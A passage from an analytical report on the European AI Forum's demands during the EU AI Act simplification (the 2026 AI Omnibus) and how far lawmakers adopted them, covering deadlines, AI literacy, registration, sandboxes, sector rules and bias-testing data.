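The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the other main interview study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. Philipp Hacker and Kilian wrote its legal proposals, and Jana Costas was responsible for the interview part, which draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. KI Bundesverband supported the project and gave the researchers access to its networks, but they also spoke to civil society groups, which the 2022 survey had left out. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the study can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

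Participants were much friendlier to the Act than the survey respondents, and most supported its aims. SAP preferred a single European law to national ones. Empion, a startup whose recruitment software is in a field the Act lists as sensitive, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and had begun preparing early. This is close to Gorzala's view that regulation is not the obstacle. The companies complained mostly about unclear rules, missing authorities and too little time.

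Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, criticised the last of these. He said companies had helped to cause the delays and found it "problematic, even hypocritical" that they then used the delays to reopen the debate. Kilian and colleagues found that startups rarely take part in writing the standards, so his criticism fits large companies better.

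Overlap with existing industry rules also affects the cost estimates. The online bank N26 estimated an overlap of about 90% between the Act's conformity assessment and the German banking rules it already follows. Tiplu, which makes medical software, said the medical device rules already implied much of what the Act requires, and wanted its existing assessor to cover the additional requirements in the same check. The extra cost for companies like these could be small if authorities accept their existing documents, but large if the companies must prepare a second set.

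## What the forum asked lawmakers to change, and what they changed

The forum set out its demands on the AI Act in its consultation statement of 14 October 2025, five weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. Searches found no comparable forum paper from the original negotiations. The forum and two other organisations had earlier called for investment in AI that reflects European values, in a joint press release covered in Agence Europe's *European Union must impose a 'third way' in field of artificial intelligence*.

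Six of the October demands concerned specific rules in the Act:

| What the forum wanted | What lawmakers adopted |
|---|---|
| High-risk rules delayed by 12 to 24 months | 16 months for Annex III, 12 months for Annex I |
| AI literacy duty removed or clarified (Article 4) | A softer duty |
| No registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3) (Article 49(2)) | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
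| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox (Article 57(7)) | No change |
| Annex I products handled through their existing laws | Yes for machinery, possible in part for other products |
| "Necessary" instead of "strictly necessary" (Article 10(5)) | "Strictly necessary" stays, but more companies may use the exception |

### From proposal to law

The Commission made its proposal on 19 November 2025, the Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Talks collapsed on 28 April because negotiators could not agree on how the Act should fit with product-safety laws, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May.

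Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started.

Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to add bans that the forum had not mentioned in its statement. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

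### More time for high-risk systems

The forum expected harmonised standards to arrive so late that companies would have only a couple of months to apply them before August 2026. It asked lawmakers to postpone the rules and the penalties, and to give companies early access to near-final drafts of the standards. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

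The Commission had proposed that the rules start applying once standards or other support were ready, with those two dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers made the dates fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can now plan for a known date, but they get no automatic extension if standards are late again. The forum estimated that companies need at least 12 months to prepare once they have the standards, so they would need them by 2 December 2026 to meet the Annex III deadline.

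Civil society groups opposed any delay. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil liberties network Liberties urged the Commission to reject out of hand calls to "stop the clock". The consumer organisation BEUC and a coalition including Amnesty and EDRi also objected to the loss of safeguards. A delay means that job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight, although data protection and discrimination law still protect them.

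In its November press release, the forum replied that companies want to meet all the requirements but cannot do so reliably without standards. This fairly describes a small company's problem, but the Act never made standards a condition of compliance. The forum also did not discuss what the people affected by these systems would lose in the meantime.

The delay could permanently exempt some products from the Act's high-risk rules. A critique on the legal site Verfassungsblog argued that the changes only delayed the rules, which is mostly true of the requirements themselves. But under Article 111(2), the rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A startup that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. The original Act had the same exemption, but the Omnibus extends it to Annex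 III products launched during a further 16 months. Frequent software changes will limit the effect, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs also objected that large American companies stood to gain from the delay, which applies to every provider regardless of size or nationality. The forum had argued that compliance costs strengthen large incumbents, and it had separately asked for longer transition periods for SMEs. Lawmakers did not adopt that narrower measure, which would have addressed the objection better than a general delay.

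### A softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 originally required companies to do what they could to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The forum complained of "severe uncertainty" about what the duty covered and how to comply. It wanted lawmakers to remove the article or at least clarify it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps companies' AI literacy duty but changes its aim. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

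This gives the forum most of the clarification it wanted. A five-person startup that trains its staff no longer has to judge whether the result is sufficient, but it must still decide how much training counts as a measure. The Commission's draft would have gone further, leaving it to the Commission and member states to encourage companies to train their staff.

### Registering a system that is not high-risk

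Suppose a startup sells a tool that only sorts job applications into folders by file format, such as PDF, Word or video. The tool at first looks high-risk because Annex III's hiring category includes tools that analyse or filter applications.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Sorting files by format fits this condition well, and the original Act's recitals give the classification of incoming documents as an example. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. This tool doesn't profile people, but it would become high-risk if the startup added a feature that ranked applicants by experience.

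Before selling the exempt tool, the startup must write down why it is not high-risk. Article 49(2) also required it to enter itself and the tool in an EU database. A company registering on its own behalf had to provide seven pieces of information:

- its name and contact details
- the name of the tool
- the tool's purpose
- the exemption condition it relied on
- a short summary of its reasons
- whether the tool was on the market
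- the member states where it was available

The forum saw no need to register systems that were not high-risk, and asked lawmakers to delete the requirement. The Commission's draft would have deleted it, but the European Parliament and Council restored it. They removed only the summary of reasons and the list of member states, so a startup now has to provide five items instead of seven. It must still keep its written assessment, which authorities can request.

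The start date for registration is not entirely clear. The Omnibus delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration rule, Article 49, is in Section 5 and formally applied from August 2026. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply until 2 December 2027, so registration presumably starts then too.

The forum's argument is reasonable for the file sorter, because a public entry about it protects almost nobody. However, providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. Without a register, an authority might never learn that a company had wrongly exempted a tool for ranking applicants. Liberties had warned against using simplification to weaken Article 6, and lawmakers justified registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The forum's proposal would also have saved little work, because providers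 would still have had to write the assessment, which takes far longer than filling in the form.

Deciding whether a product counts as high-risk may be harder than registering it. The Commission published draft guidelines with examples on 19 May 2026, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The rules are easy to misread, and the forum's own statement wrongly describes the Article 6(3) exemption as covering Annex I systems as well as Annex III ones.

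### What a sandbox is worth

Gorzala had praised the Act's sandboxes as room to experiment, but the forum thought they offered startups too little in return for the work. Under Article 57(7), a company that completes a sandbox receives written proof of what it did there and a report. It can use both as evidence, and authorities must take them into account favourably, but it still has to show that its system complies. The forum wanted successful completion to create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does.

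The European Parliament and Council did not change Article 57(7). They gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before. They also allowed the AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps. The European Commission had planned to open one from 2028.

Few startups will be able to use the EU sandbox. It covers systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or another company in its group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A startup that builds on someone else's model would normally need a national sandbox.

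There is good reason to be wary of the forum's proposal. The European AI Forum's own *EU Innovation Act* (2025), published twelve days before its statement on the Omnibus, criticized sandboxes for having different rules and limited capacity in different member states. If completing any of them created a presumption of conformity, companies would have an incentive to choose the most lenient authority. The forum did propose common EU principles and mutual recognition, which could reduce this problem if they were in place before the presumption. A product can also change after it leaves the sandbox, so the presumption would need to lapse if the product changes.

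### AI inside regulated products

Annex I has two parts. Companies must apply the AI Act alongside existing product law for products in Section A, such as medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU is to build the Act's requirements into each sector's own rules.

The forum warned that applying both sets of rules would duplicate documents, overload outside assessors and create conflicting technical requirements. It wanted companies to meet the high-risk duties through their existing product laws. It also wanted the Act to work as "maximum harmonisation", which would stop member states from adding stricter rules. The forum named the automotive, medical, machinery and aviation sectors as examples, although cars and aircraft were already in Section B.

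Machinery has now joined them. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act's. Medical devices and the other products in Section A remain there, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies can skip parts of the AI Act because their product law protects people at least as well. How much this helps a medical startup depends on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

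Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI feature that only improves a machine's efficiency or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Kara (2026), in *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, argues that separating industrial AI from the Act could fragment the rules and favour established companies over startups. That is plausible for a startup selling the same image-recognition system to makers of machines and medical devices, since it would have to follow two sets of AI rules. An established machine builder would have an easier time because it already knows its sector's law. The forum asked for sectoral routes in the same paper in which it complained about fragmentation, and did not discuss this conflict.

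### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether its hiring software treats ethnic groups differently, but EU data protection law generally restricts using it. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The forum said startups could not tell when this was lawful and had to delete data they needed for long-term checks. It asked for the ordinary standard of "necessary" instead.

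The Commission's draft used the forum's preferred word, but the European Parliament and Council restored "strictly necessary". They moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models. A company can therefore use the exception to test a chatbot for bias, even if the chatbot is not high-risk.

The conditions are still strict. The company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The forum's complaint about long-term checks still applies because of this deletion requirement.

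The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026), its response of 15 March to a separate proposal on data protection, addressed privacy concerns more fully. The forum denied that the proposal created an "AI exception", since companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights and people could still object. It also asked for narrow limits on the use of sensitive data in AI training. In October it had wanted companies to be able to reuse personal data for AI training if this served compliance or safety. By March it was more cautious, and wanted lawmakers to state that a new rule on reusing data for research did not cover commercial training without a public interest. It gave a legal reason for this and a tactical one, that a broader reading would be "politically damaging" in Parliament.

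### Relief for small mid-caps and the remaining demands

Small mid-caps, the companies just above SME size, have fewer than 750 staff, and turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million. The forum did not ask lawmakers to help them in its October statement, but it welcomed that help in November. Small mid-caps can now use simplified technical documentation, and authorities must take their size into account when assessing their quality management. The lower of the two maximum fines also applies to them for most breaches. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

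The Omnibus also extends the simplified quality management system to SMEs, but not to those with partner or linked enterprises. A startup in which a large corporation owns a quarter of the shares would therefore normally not qualify.

The forum had less success with its broader ideas:

- **One impact assessment.** It wanted a single assessment to cover both data protection and fundamental rights. Deployers still have to do both where both apply, but can reuse parts of the first in the second.
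- **One reporting channel.** It wanted companies to report data breaches and AI failures in one place. The AI Omnibus does not create such a channel, though the separate data proposal included a single entry point for breach reports.
- **Open source.** It wanted to exempt non-commercial developers, but its proposed wording would have covered any model released under an open licence, including one from a large company. Lawmakers did not adopt it.
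- **A "right to error".** It wanted startups to have a chance to correct a first mistake before facing a penalty, if they had caused no harm and acted without intent. Authorities may issue warnings, but companies have no right to one.

Three other papers from autumn 2025 covered matters outside the AI Act. *28th Regime* (European AI Forum, 2025) supported a single EU company law for innovative firms, in the form of a directly applicable regulation. The Innovation Act paper asked for measures such as letting startups use data and AI models as collateral for loans. The paper on AI adoption (European AI Forum, 2025) complained that the Commission's strategy lacked clear measures.

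In 2026 the forum focused increasingly on Europe's dependence on foreign technology. In March it wrote to the EU's supercomputing body about European control of planned AI computing centres (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). In June it called for a summit on AI sovereignty after the United States restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. That month it also asked the Commission to clarify how copyright law applies to AI training.

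### How much influence the forum had

As the forum said, the Commission's proposal took up many of its demands, but other organisations had made some of them earlier. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE began its campaign in early 2025 and made detailed recommendations in June, four months before the forum's statement, according to its paper *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also sought a delay. In March 2026, in a joint statement published by ERT, a group of industry associations asked for a separate law to postpone the deadlines quickly.

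The delay would probably have happened without the forum. Lawmakers justified it by pointing to late standards and missing national authorities. Both problems were obvious by autumn 2025, and with August 2026 approaching, the Commission had a strong reason to act.

The forum's request for a presumption of conformity after a sandbox is a better test of its influence than its requests for more time, because it would have required a new legal benefit. Lawmakers did not grant it. The forum also did better with the Commission, which proposed relaxing the literacy duty, registration and the "strictly necessary" standard, than with Parliament and the Council, which restored all three. Any influence it had was therefore probably greatest before the Commission published its proposal, when many others in industry were expressing similar views.

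Industry seems to have had better access at that stage than its critics. In ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), 35 organisations and researchers complained that discussion of the Omnibus had been limited to "Reality Checks" attended mostly by industry. The European AI Forum may have helped by adding smaller companies' views to a campaign that larger ones were already running. Showing that it changed a particular provision would require drafts, meeting records or officials' accounts that connect the wording to the forum, and the forum's published papers contain no such evidence.
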